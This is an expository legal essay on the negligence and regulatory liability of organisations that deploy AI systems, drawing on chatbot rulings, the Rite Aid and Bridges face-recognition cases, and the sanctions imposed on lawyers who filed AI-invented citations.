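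The law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) says the Hamm judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the Canadian and German cases may show courts in effect making companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what chatbots say on their websites. Strict liability describes the main reasoning in Hamm better than it describes *Moffatt*, which still required a finding of negligence.

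DLA Piper knew of no similar American decision. California's AB 316, a 2025 law, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) think that South African courts may well reason as the Canadian tribunal did, although no reported case had tested the point by October 2026.

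A Chinese court reached a different result. A general chatbot gave a user wrong information, then "promised" 100,000 yuan in compensation if its answer proved wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there and lost. Song and Wang report that the court found the chatbot's provider had taken reasonable care, because it had used common industry methods to improve accuracy and warned users that answers might be wrong. Neither side appealed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The ruling is compatible with *Moffatt*, because people can ask a general chatbot about anything and its provider cannot check every answer in advance, whereas Air Canada only had to compare its chatbot's answer with its own refund policy.

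### New York's chatbot for businesses

In October 2023 Mayor Eric Adams's administration launched a chatbot to tell business owners about New York City's rules. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services, and ran on Microsoft's AI service, which gives customers access to general-purpose models. The administration promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages" when it announced the launch, the news site The City (2024) reported.

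Reporters from The City and The Markup tested New York City's chatbot in early 2024. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it suggested that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Its answers would also have led employers to take a cut of their workers' tips, and it could not correctly state the minimum wage. These are ordinary questions for a business owner, and the city could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own published rules before launch.

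The city left the chatbot online. A spokesperson told Engadget that the site clearly marked it as a pilot and encouraged users to double-check its answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that Adams acknowledged the problems but said the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve. NYU's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich called the decision "reckless and irresponsible". The city strengthened the warning, improved some answers and appeared to narrow the range of questions the chatbot would answer. By January 2026 visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

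That month the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had read the reporters' articles and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the errors became public. In August, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) reported that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how government should use AI.

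### What notice changes

No court is known to have ruled on the MyCity chatbot, and New York law protects cities from many negligence claims over government functions. The legal effect of the reporters' articles would be easier to see if the chatbot had belonged to a private company, such as a payroll firm advising small employers.

Before the articles appeared, an employer who had followed the chatbot's advice on tips would have had to show that the firm had constructive knowledge of the error, meaning that reasonable testing would have revealed it. Afterwards, the employer could produce the articles to show that the firm had actual notice, and a court would ask what the firm had done about the errors. Under the Hand formula, a known error raises the probability of harm and usually reduces the burden of precaution, because the firm knows which answers to correct.

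Adams had a point about real-world experience, since some faults appear only when the public starts asking questions. That can justify a limited trial with users who know they are testing the system, but not leaving known errors about tips on an official website. The firm also could not safely correct only the answers that reporters had printed, because a reasonable deployer would infer from errors about wages, housing and cash payments that other legal answers were probably wrong too.

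Air Canada received notice too late to affect Moffatt's claim, because Moffatt had bought the tickets three months before the employee admitted the error. If the chatbot had given another passenger the same answer in March 2023, that passenger would have had a stronger case. The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work, so a complaint can count as notice even if customer service never passes it to the people who maintain the chatbot.

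Aesthetify switched the chatbot off as soon as the consumer association complained. It then instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when asked about specialists and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The company still lost, partly because it refused to sign a binding promise not to repeat the claims. The judges also treated the easy repair as evidence that the company could have prevented the error before launch. American federal courts generally do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, because doing so could discourage repairs, but they may admit the repair as evidence if the defendant denies that the precaution was feasible.

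### Whether a disclaimer is enough

A deployer might argue that it told people not to rely on the chatbot, and there is good legal authority for this defence. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the English case that first allowed claims for financial loss caused by careless statements, a bank had given a favourable reference for a customer "without responsibility". The House of Lords held that the bank was not liable because of those words. A clear warning can likewise make it unreasonable to rely on a chatbot, and Moffatt had to prove that his reliance was reasonable. The Hangzhou court also counted the provider's warnings in its favour, though together with its technical measures.

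English law later restricted the defence. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords held that a surveyor who had carelessly valued a modest house could not rely on a disclaimer against the buyer, because the disclaimer was unreasonable under a statute on unfair terms. *Moffatt* does not settle how a Canadian court would treat an express warning, since Air Canada relied on a link to the correct page and on contract terms it never produced. The legal scholar Kelvin Low asked whether those terms would have held up against a consumer even if Air Canada had produced them.

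The Hamm court rejected the argument that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The judges said that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust it. A court in Munich took a similar view of the AI summaries above Google's search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Google, which both builds and operates the system, said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

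In MyCity's strengthened warning, the city told visitors to double-check every answer and not to use the answers "as legal or professional advice". But it had launched the chatbot to tell businesses what the rules were. A shopkeeper who followed the warning would have had to read the official page every time, which would have made the chatbot little more than a search tool. The city also warned only in general terms that answers might be wrong, without mentioning the errors it knew about in answers on tips and housing vouchers. A court could find such a vague warning as inadequate as the implant maker's in *Hollis v Dow Corning*.

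A warning also helps only if users heed it. If 300 employers receive a wrong answer about tips in a month and two-thirds of them check it, the other 100 still act on it. Blocking the question and showing the official page instead would take little work and prevent nearly all of these mistakes, so a firm that knew of the error could hardly claim that the warning alone was reasonable care. The workers who lose their tips and the tenants whom landlords turn away have not seen the disclaimer or agreed to any terms.

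In October 2026 Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for companies that use automated customer service in New York City. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that companies would have to disclose that a system is automated, offer customers a person to talk to and avoid giving incorrect information. Fines would start at $525 for a first violation and reach $3,500 for the third and any later ones.

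## Rite Aid and South Wales Police: asking the supplier and testing before use

In two cases about face recognition, an American regulator and an English appeal court examined what the deployer had found out about the system before using it, which the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not do. Face recognition software compares a face on camera with stored photographs, and it can match the wrong person or miss the right one. A general-purpose model can go wrong in many more ways, but the cases are still relevant to such models. South Wales Police and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had each bought their system from a supplier, and each was criticised for learning too little about it before using it on the public.

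### How Rite Aid used face recognition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company had used face recognition in some of its shops from 2012 to 2020 without telling customers. Security staff were told to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and they built a watchlist of tens of thousands of people they suspected of shoplifting or other offences. Cameras captured the face of everyone who came in, and the software gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, employees received a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alert generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match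 from a weak one.

Thousands of the alerts were wrong. Over five days, the software produced more than 900 alerts for one person on the watchlist, in more than 130 shops across the country. A photograph that staff in the Bronx added in May 2020 had set off over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl because of a false match. In another shop, employees called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her to a photograph of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

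Software with a low error rate can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, with invented figures, that it wrongly flags one innocent shopper in 1,000, that a shop has 1,000 customers a day, and that someone on the watchlist comes in once every ten days. The shop will then receive about ten false alerts for every true one, although the supplier could truthfully say that its software is right about 99.9% of innocent customers. The share of alerts that are false depends on how many customers a shop has and how many of them are on the list, which Rite Aid could find out in its own shops but a supplier could not find out in a laboratory.

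### What Rite Aid had not found out

According to the FTC, Rite Aid never seriously considered what a false match would do to a customer. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". The FTC called the risks to customers reasonably foreseeable, since Rite Aid had told staff to call the police and soon knew that some alerts were false. The FTC did not suggest that anyone should have predicted a particular mistake, such as the blonde photograph.

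Rite Aid also did not ask its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software for accuracy. It should have asked, because the supplier's contract gave "no representations or warranties as to the accuracy and reliability of the product" and disclaimed responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid then tried the software in a few shops without counting the false alerts. When it changed suppliers, it again did not ask for test results, although by then it knew or should have known about the false matches. The second supplier warned in its alerts that a match was only "PROBABLE" and advised discretion.

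Software companies routinely disclaim liability, so a disclaimer is weak evidence that a product is bad. But a buyer that has signed one will struggle to argue that it relied on the supplier's assurances, and the disclaimer does not bind the buyer's customers.

Some of the alleged failures involved information Rite Aid already had. Its first supplier had told it that photograph quality was extremely important, and Rite Aid wrote rules about lighting, angle and facial expression, but staff regularly broke them. One employee told the supplier that most of the enrolled images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. A deployer that ignores instructions it has read is in a worse legal position than one that never received any, because it cannot claim that it did not know.

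Rite Aid's policy called for one or two hours of training, but the company almost never checked that employees had received it. The training materials mostly covered how to use the app and add photographs, with little or nothing about false matches. Staff were also supposed to record what happened after each alert, but they did not do so for about two-thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. Rite Aid therefore could not calculate how often the system was wrong, even after using it for eight years.

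The FTC also alleged that the system was especially likely to harm Black, Asian, Latino and women customers. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores. Rite Aid had never checked whether accuracy varied by race or sex.

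### The settlement and the FTC's later change of policy

Rite Aid agreed to a court order to settle the case. The order bans it from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years, and the FTC also required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) notes that Rite Aid paid no fine. The order's other conditions cover any automated system that uses biometric information, such as faces or voices, for security. Perkins Coie's *FTC Signals Tough Line in First AI Discrimination Case Under Section 5* (2024) and Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid over Facial Recognition* set them out in detail. Before using such a system, Rite Aid must:

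- put a qualified employee in charge of a written programme for monitoring it;
- assess in writing how wrong results could hurt customers physically, financially, emotionally or in their reputation;
- look for risks that such harm would fall more heavily on people of a particular race, sex, age or disability;
- have "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the system is accurate;
- put safeguards in place against the risks it has identified, including training for every employee who will use the system;
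- tell customers that it is using the system.

Rite Aid must repeat the evaluation every twelve months and keep a record of wrong results and what staff did because of them. The FTC says the company must shut the system down if it has reason to believe that inaccuracy is contributing to a risk of harm.

A settlement sets no precedent, and no court decided whether the allegations were true. Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023) reports that Rite Aid said it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations and that they concerned a pilot, in a limited number of stores, that it had ended more than three years earlier. The order shows what one regulator considered reasonable at the end of 2023. Perkins Coie concluded from it that companies that use AI, not only those that develop it, are responsible for its accuracy.

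The FTC would probably not bring all of this case today. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration (Holland & Knight, 2026) and to seek changes to existing orders where appropriate (Mondaq, *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*). On 7 August 2026 the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue claims based on "unfair discrimination" or disparate impact (reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *FTC Ditches 'Disparate Impact'*, 2026). Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, without proof that anyone intended it. Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Updates (August 3* (2026) adds that the agency modified existing compliance obligations to match.

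The new policy undermines the allegations about race and sex, and makes the corresponding conditions in Rite Aid's order vulnerable. It does not affect the allegations about accuracy, photographs, training and monitoring, since a false accusation of theft injures a customer of any race. But the FTC's focus may have shifted from carelessness by companies that buy AI systems to deception by companies that market them, which is the subject of a policy statement that the FTC (2026) proposed in July.

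### The equality duty in *Bridges*

South Wales Police used software called NeoFace Watch, made by a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC, to look for wanted people in crowds. It compared faces from a live camera with a watchlist and deleted those that did not match, according to the court's media summary, which barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020) quotes. If the software found a match, two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone approached the person. Edward Bridges brought a legal challenge over two days on which the force used the system, one in December 2017 and the other in March 2018.

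In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), Bridges won on three grounds in the Court of Appeal. Two concerned privacy and data protection. The third was the public sector equality duty, under which British public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The duty concerns how a public body makes a decision, not whether the result is fair. It applies before a policy starts and for as long as the policy continues. The judges said that a body lacking the information it needs must take reasonable steps to get it.

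Bridges did not allege that NeoFace Watch was biased. The lower court had counted this against him, holding that the force had no specific reason to suspect a problem. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make public bodies look for problems they might otherwise miss.

Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain of Michigan State University, explained that face recognition software learns from a set of photographs and may make more mistakes about groups that are poorly represented in the set. He said that to check for bias, the force would at least need to know how many men and women, and how many people of different races, the set contained, but the force apparently did not know this.

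Paul Roberts, a senior employee of the supplier, replied that the photographs showed roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that their exact make-up was commercially sensitive. Jain answered that these assurances could not show that the software was unbiased. The judges did not decide who was right. They pointed out that the force had obtained Roberts's statement only to answer the lawsuit, and had never tried to satisfy itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification".

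The force also relied on figures from one of its officers, Dominic Edgell. He had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and found that 98.5% of the false ones concerned white people. He saw no sign of bias. But he did not know how many people of each race had walked past the cameras, because the system had deleted their faces to protect their privacy. His figures are therefore consistent with bias in either direction. Only about three of the false alerts concerned people who were not white. If the cameras had scanned 50,000 faces and 500 belonged to people who were not white, their rate of false alerts would be 0.6%, against 0.41% for white people. If 5,000 did, the rates would be 0.06% and 0.46%.

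The court also rejected the human check as an answer to the complaint. People misidentify strangers too, and checking individual matches would not make up for the force's alleged failure to gather information. The project's status as a trial did not excuse the force either, because the judges thought that gathering information was, if anything, more important during a trial. Their remark applies well to New York City and Rite Aid, which had both described their systems as pilots, since an organisation learns little from a pilot if it does not count the errors.

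The court granted only a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully.

### Why commercial secrecy was no excuse

The judges called the supplier's wish for confidentiality understandable, but held that the force still had to meet its own equality duty, which it could not delegate. The supplier owed no such duty to the people of Cardiff. If its refusal had excused the force from making inquiries, a public body could have avoided the duty by buying from a secretive company.

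The force had several ways to find out more. It could have made disclosure a condition of the purchase before signing the contract, when the supplier could still lose the sale. It could have proposed that an independent expert inspect the training data and report only the conclusions. It could also have tested the software's output, which does not require access to the training data.

Such a test would need to be fairly large. If the software wrongly flags one face in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 volunteers from each ethnic group would produce about one false alert per group, too few to compare. With photographs of 100,000 consenting people per group, the force could expect about 100 false alerts for a group with that error rate and 200 for a group with twice the rate, too large a difference to be chance. Photographs are clearer than pictures of a moving crowd, so a smaller test on the street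 would still be useful. Roberts said NEC typically released a new version of the software every year, so the force would have to repeat at least part of the test. A deployer would have to do the same when its provider replaces one language model with another.

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, see *Bridges* as part of a wider trend for courts to make governments, rather than the people affected, test algorithms for discrimination. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner objected that psychologists had developed and validated the tests of his risk of reoffending mostly on non-Indigenous people. The prison service had a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to use accurate information. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty by not researching this credible, long-standing concern,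 even though the prisoner could not show that the tests were wrong about him. Maxwell and Tomlinson say it is less clear what courts would require if an algorithm were new and nobody had found bias in similar ones. An organisation deploying a language model could seldom use that uncertainty to excuse a failure to test for invented answers, because they are a well-known fault.

### How far the cases apply to negligence

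Neither was a negligence case. The FTC had to allege that Rite Aid's practices were likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. Bridges had to show only that South Wales Police had followed an inadequate process. Humiliation alone is often not enough for a negligence claim, so a customer wrongly accused of theft might do better to sue for defamation or false imprisonment.

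The FTC's account of reasonable steps fits negligence well, because its test weighs likely harm against benefits, much as the Hand formula weighs likely harm against the burden of precautions. Asking a supplier for its test results is a very small burden. But because a claimant must also prove causation, they would do better to rely on Rite Aid's failure to count false alerts in its pilot than on its failure to ask the supplier. If the supplier had replied with excellent laboratory results, Rite Aid would probably have gone ahead anyway and harmed the same customers. Counting the false alerts would have shown Rite Aid how the system performed in its own shops.

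*Bridges* is harder to apply. The equality duty binds public bodies, not private companies, but Gowling WLG's *Facial recognition* suggests that courts expect any user of such systems to satisfy itself that they are not biased. A claimant in negligence would have to show what the missing test would have revealed, though *Keefe* may make that easier in England. The human check would also matter more in negligence, because the issue there is whether the deployer took enough care. A trained officer who compares two faces makes a mistaken stop less likely, but Rite Aid's employees offered much weaker protection because they had little training and no confidence scores.

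A supplier's secrecy can partly excuse a deployer in negligence. Constructive knowledge depends on what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, so a court should not treat the deployer as knowing facts that the supplier would have refused to disclose. The deployer may still have been careless to use the system without those facts, especially if it could have tested the system itself.

### Deployers with little bargaining power

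A police force buying expensive software can negotiate, but a clinic that pays a monthly fee for a chatbot cannot make a large AI company disclose its training data. Hospitals and banks also often depend on what their suppliers choose to tell them. The clinic needs the data less than the police did, because even a full list of the texts used to train a language model would not show how it answers patients' questions about their medicines. To find out, the clinic could, for example, put 200 typical questions to the chatbot twice, once in fluent English and once in the English of somebody still learning the language, and have a nurse compare the answers. This would take a few days and would not need the provider's agreement, as long as its terms allow such testing.

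The clinic should still put its questions to the vendor in writing. If the vendor will not say which model it uses, or whether anyone has tested it on medical questions, the clinic has reason to be cautious. A court would treat a clinic that asked, was refused and then ran its own test more leniently than one that, like Rite Aid, never asked. Several clinics could also share the cost of an independent expert.

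If the clinic can neither get an answer nor run a useful test, it can limit the chatbot to booking appointments, choose another product or do without one. Reasonable care does not require a small deployer to obtain information that it has no power to make the supplier disclose. But its lack of bargaining power does not justify using the chatbot for medical questions, and that choice would be harder to defend the more serious the possible injury.

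## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

A deployer that can learn little about a model might check every answer instead. Courts have considered this kind of checking most often in cases where lawyers relied on AI for legal research and cited decisions that do not exist. These are mostly disciplinary rulings, not negligence judgments. But they span more than three years, so they show how quickly invented citations went from a fault that a lawyer could claim never to have heard of to one that every lawyer must guard against.

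### The plea of ignorance in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that Mata had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts and did not know the federal and international law involved, and his firm's research subscription gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from the press and his family and thought was a "super search engine". He asked it for cases that supported his argument, then for more, and it made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting filing on 1 March 2023 after reading it for style, without looking up any of the cases.

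Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and in April the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz had searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, without success, but he later told the court, "I just never thought it could be made up." He put together ChatGPT's excerpts, and LoDuca filed them.

In June 2023, Judge Castel ordered two lawyers, Schwartz and LoDuca, and their firm to pay $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he had to find bad faith, and he wrote that poor research alone "would merely have been objectively unreasonable". He found bad faith in Schwartz's conduct after the first filing. Once opposing counsel had questioned the cases and Schwartz's own search had failed, Schwartz knew they were probably fake and avoided confirming it, which the law can treat as knowledge. LoDuca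 had not used ChatGPT, but he had sworn to the documents without making any inquiry, and Castel held that this was also bad faith.

Objectively unreasonable research is enough for negligence, even without bad faith, so both lawyers were probably careless from the first filing. Lawyers already had a duty to make reasonable inquiries before filing, so Castel did not need to decide whether a reasonable lawyer in March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, would have known that it could invent cases. That question would matter more to a business with no long-standing rule about checking its sources.

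Mata would have struggled to win a negligence claim against his lawyers, because better research would probably not have saved his injury claim. Judge Castel dismissed it as out of time on the same day he sanctioned the lawyers.

### How the excuse disappeared

In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients had been paralysed in 1947 because disinfectant seeped into their anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital staff had not been negligent, because nobody in their position knew of this risk until a textbook described it in 1951. Lord Denning said that the court must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". A hospital that stored ampoules in the same way after 1951 could not have used this defence.

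*Mata* publicised the risk of relying on AI for legal research, but it changed behaviour less than people expected. The programmer Simon Willison had predicted that the publicity would stop many lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called this assumption naive.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on content invented by AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at about 712 in late December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, analysed the database and found that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American decisions. The company counted 4 American decisions involving lawyers in 2023, 14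 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The figures do not show how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many documents lawyers prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. Some of the increase may come from judges checking more carefully. Most of the American entries concern people who represented themselves. Many entries record only a warning, and Vaquill AI found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 that involve lawyers. The database does not identify the AI tool in most of those 587.

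The numbers also don't separate lawyers who had never heard of the problem from lawyers who knew about it and did not check their citations. This difference doesn't matter for constructive knowledge, because a court asks what a reasonable lawyer would have known.

In June 2025, the English High Court dealt with two such cases together in *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025). In the first, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases against Haringey council. Regan notes in *The insider* (2025) that nobody had given an accepted explanation of where they came from, although AI was suspected. In the second, a solicitor relied without checking on legal research that his client had done with AI tools, and eighteen of the cases cited did not exist. The judges considered contempt proceedings but instead referred both lawyers to their regulators,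 as Kingsley Napley's *Judgment handed down in "fake cases" judicial review* (2025) explains. The solicitor was referred even though it was his client who had used the AI.

By 2026 American appeal courts were rejecting ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 for a document with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She pointed to years of news stories, training courses, articles and warnings from judges, without asking whether this lawyer had seen any of them.

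About six weeks later, the Sixth Circuit extended the point to specialist products in *United States v. Farris* (2026). Steven Howe, a lawyer with a 40-year career, had used CoCounsel, the AI tool of the legal database Westlaw, to draft two documents in a criminal appeal. He told the court he was not familiar with the program. The judges said lawyers should not use technology without knowing how it can contribute to inaccuracies, even if it comes from a trusted supplier. They removed Howe from the case and denied him payment for the appeal.

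Unlike Schwartz, Howe had cited only real authorities, but some of the quotations were false, and he had said that one decision reversed a longer sentence when it had upheld that sentence. A lawyer who remembered only the lesson of *Mata* might have checked that the cases existed and missed these errors. In three years, therefore, the risk a reasonable lawyer had to know about had changed from ChatGPT inventing a case to a professional research tool misreporting a real one.

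The same reasoning applies to other deployers. An insurer or a clinic that adopts a language model in late 2026 cannot plausibly say it did not know that such models sometimes invent things. But it cannot learn from general publicity how often its own model does so, or on which questions.

### Error rates of legal research tools

Even for lawyers, the published error rates are old. Magesh and colleagues tested specialist legal research tools on a set of questions in 2024 and published the results in 2025. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the error rates as 17% to 33%. These tools search a database of real legal documents before answering, which was supposed to stop them from making things up. The rates include answers that cite a real case for something it does not support, so they do not measure the share of citations that were invented.

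In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit judges in *LNU v. Blanche* said they knew of no more recent independent data and accepted that the rates might have fallen. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so the old figures are a poor guide to a tool a firm buys today.

A firm that wants a current error rate can measure it. If its lawyers ask the tool 100 questions from areas they know well and find three wrong answers, the true error rate on such questions is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. That range is too wide to justify relying on the tool unchecked, but the lawyers may learn more from the three wrong answers than from the rate. If all three misstate which side won, for example, the lawyers know to check for that mistake.

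### The American and English professional standards

Most states have adapted the model rules of the American Bar Association (ABA) for their own lawyers. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA said that lawyers need not become experts in AI, but must reasonably understand the capabilities and limits of the specific tool they use, or draw on the knowledge of someone who does. They must also keep that understanding current, because the typical error can change, as it had between 2023 and Howe's case.

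The amount of checking the ABA requires depends on the tool and the task. It gives the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts herself and finding the summaries accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the others. In effect, the ABA lets her replace some of the checking with what she has learned about the tool by testing it.

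The High Court's guidance in *Ayinde* is stricter about legal research. The judges said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT could not do such research reliably, and that a lawyer who uses AI for it, or relies on someone who has, must check the results against authoritative sources such as the official law reports. The duty to check does not depend on that assessment of the tools, which dates from June 2025, and the judges did not suggest that a lawyer who had tested a tool could skip the check.

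English guidance also requires lawyers to understand the AI tools they use. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, told them in 2024 that using reliable AI tools was not improper but that each barrister must properly understand them, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce treats a lawyer's lack of understanding as possible negligence, as Mandagere reports. More detailed rules may follow. *Lawyers using AI* (Pratt, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council has published an interim report and consulted on the use of AI to prepare court documents.

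In practice, American judges are as strict as English ones about citations in court documents, however thoroughly a lawyer has tested the AI tool. The ABA's flexibility matters mainly for work that no court will read, which is closer to what most deployers use AI for.

### Whether checking can replace understanding

*LNU v. Blanche* provides the strongest judicial support for checking alone. Two immigration lawyers in California, Mike Sethi and William Rounds, employed law graduates, not yet qualified as lawyers, to write their legal arguments. The firm prohibited AI, and neither lawyer normally read the cases the graduates cited. Sethi filed documents with invented cases and quotations, and both men told the court that the invented cases were typing errors. The Ninth Circuit suspended them from practising before it for six months, mainly because they had not been candid.

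The judges held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false document, not by researching it badly. Whether anyone at the firm had used AI or knew that it makes mistakes therefore mattered only to the question of candour. A lawyer who reads every case she cites has done what the court requires, even if she knows nothing about language models.

A lawyer who carefully reads every cited case will find the wrong citations, whatever the model's error rate. If a document cites 20 cases and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With a 1% error rate, it is still about 18%. She has to read all 20 at either rate, which takes five hours at 15 minutes a case. The check is practical, relies on a source other than the model, and can be finished before anyone suffers harm.

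But a person needs some understanding of the model to know what counts as a check. Schwartz did try to verify *Varghese* by asking ChatGPT whether it was a real case, and got the reply that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis. Howe worked on the AI's first draft for six hours without noticing the false quotations. The Ninth Circuit thought subtle inaccuracies might be more dangerous to the profession than invented cases, because finding them often requires close reading of the source.

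Lawyers also cannot rely on somebody else to catch the error. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in *LNU*. The law firm Steptoe reports that both sides filed invented citations in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, and that the judge removed all four lawyers from the case in June 2026. Charlotin lists a Georgia case in which the errors involved both a prosecutor and a judge, and the state's Supreme Court set aside the trial court's order.

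Checking is much less useful for catching omissions. A lawyer can read every case cited in an AI research memo and still miss a recent decision that defeats her argument, because the memo omits it. To find it, she would have to redo the research by other means, so the AI would have saved her little time.

Lawyers already deal with this problem when they sort documents for a lawsuit. Suppose a model goes through 100,000 documents and marks 10,000 as relevant. The lawyers read all 10,000 and agree about 8,000 of them. This shows them every document the model wrongly included, but not the relevant ones among the 90,000 it rejected. To estimate how many it missed, they read a random 1,500 of the rejected documents and find that 30, or 2%, are relevant. The model has therefore missed about 1,800 relevant documents and found 8,000 out of about 9,800, or about 82%. The lawyers can now decide whether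 that is good enough. This is local validation. It is not a check of the model's output in the sense that the Ninth Circuit meant, because the lawyers have left 88,500 documents unread.

Volume causes a similar difficulty. If an insurer's model writes 5,000 letters a day and an employee needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. The insurer could instead check 200 letters a day, which would soon reveal a common fault, but the other 4,800 would be sent without anyone reading them first.

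The rule in *LNU* depends on the pause between drafting a document and signing it, and many commercial uses of AI have no such pause. On an insurer's telephone claims line, for example, the caller hears the answer as soon as the model produces it, so nobody can check it first. A supervisor who listens to the recording the next day may find that the caller has already given up a valid claim. The insurer has to learn before launch which questions the model answers badly, so that it can send callers who ask them to a person.

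### The individual's duty and the firm's duty

Someone who signs a document can check it, but usually does not choose the software, the training or the time available. Courts increasingly treat checking the document and providing those resources as separate responsibilities. In *Mata*, Castel made the firm jointly liable under a federal rule that holds law firms responsible for their lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. The firm had also contributed to the problem, because Schwartz turned to ChatGPT after the firm's research subscription proved inadequate. The firm later bought a better one.

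In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the Northern District of California sanctioned Katherine Cervantes for filing a letter that cited a non-existent case, and later sanctioned Lenden Webb, the senior lawyer at her firm, who had not signed it. Webb had to pay $1,001 and take four hours of training. He had also ignored several court orders, but Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that the sanction was primarily for failing to supervise Cervantes, which appears to be rare. The judge noted that a supervisor's duty is separate from that of the junior lawyer who does the work. The judge's standing instructions also require anyone who uses AI in a case before him to have competent training and to understand the tool's limitations and risks.

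The ABA tells law firm managers to set clear policies on which uses of AI they permit, but a policy is not enough if nobody enforces it. Sethi and Rounds had banned AI, but this did not help them, because anyone who had read the cases would have discovered that the graduates were breaking the ban. In *Ayinde*, the High Court said that written guidance had not been enough to stop the misuse of AI, and called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

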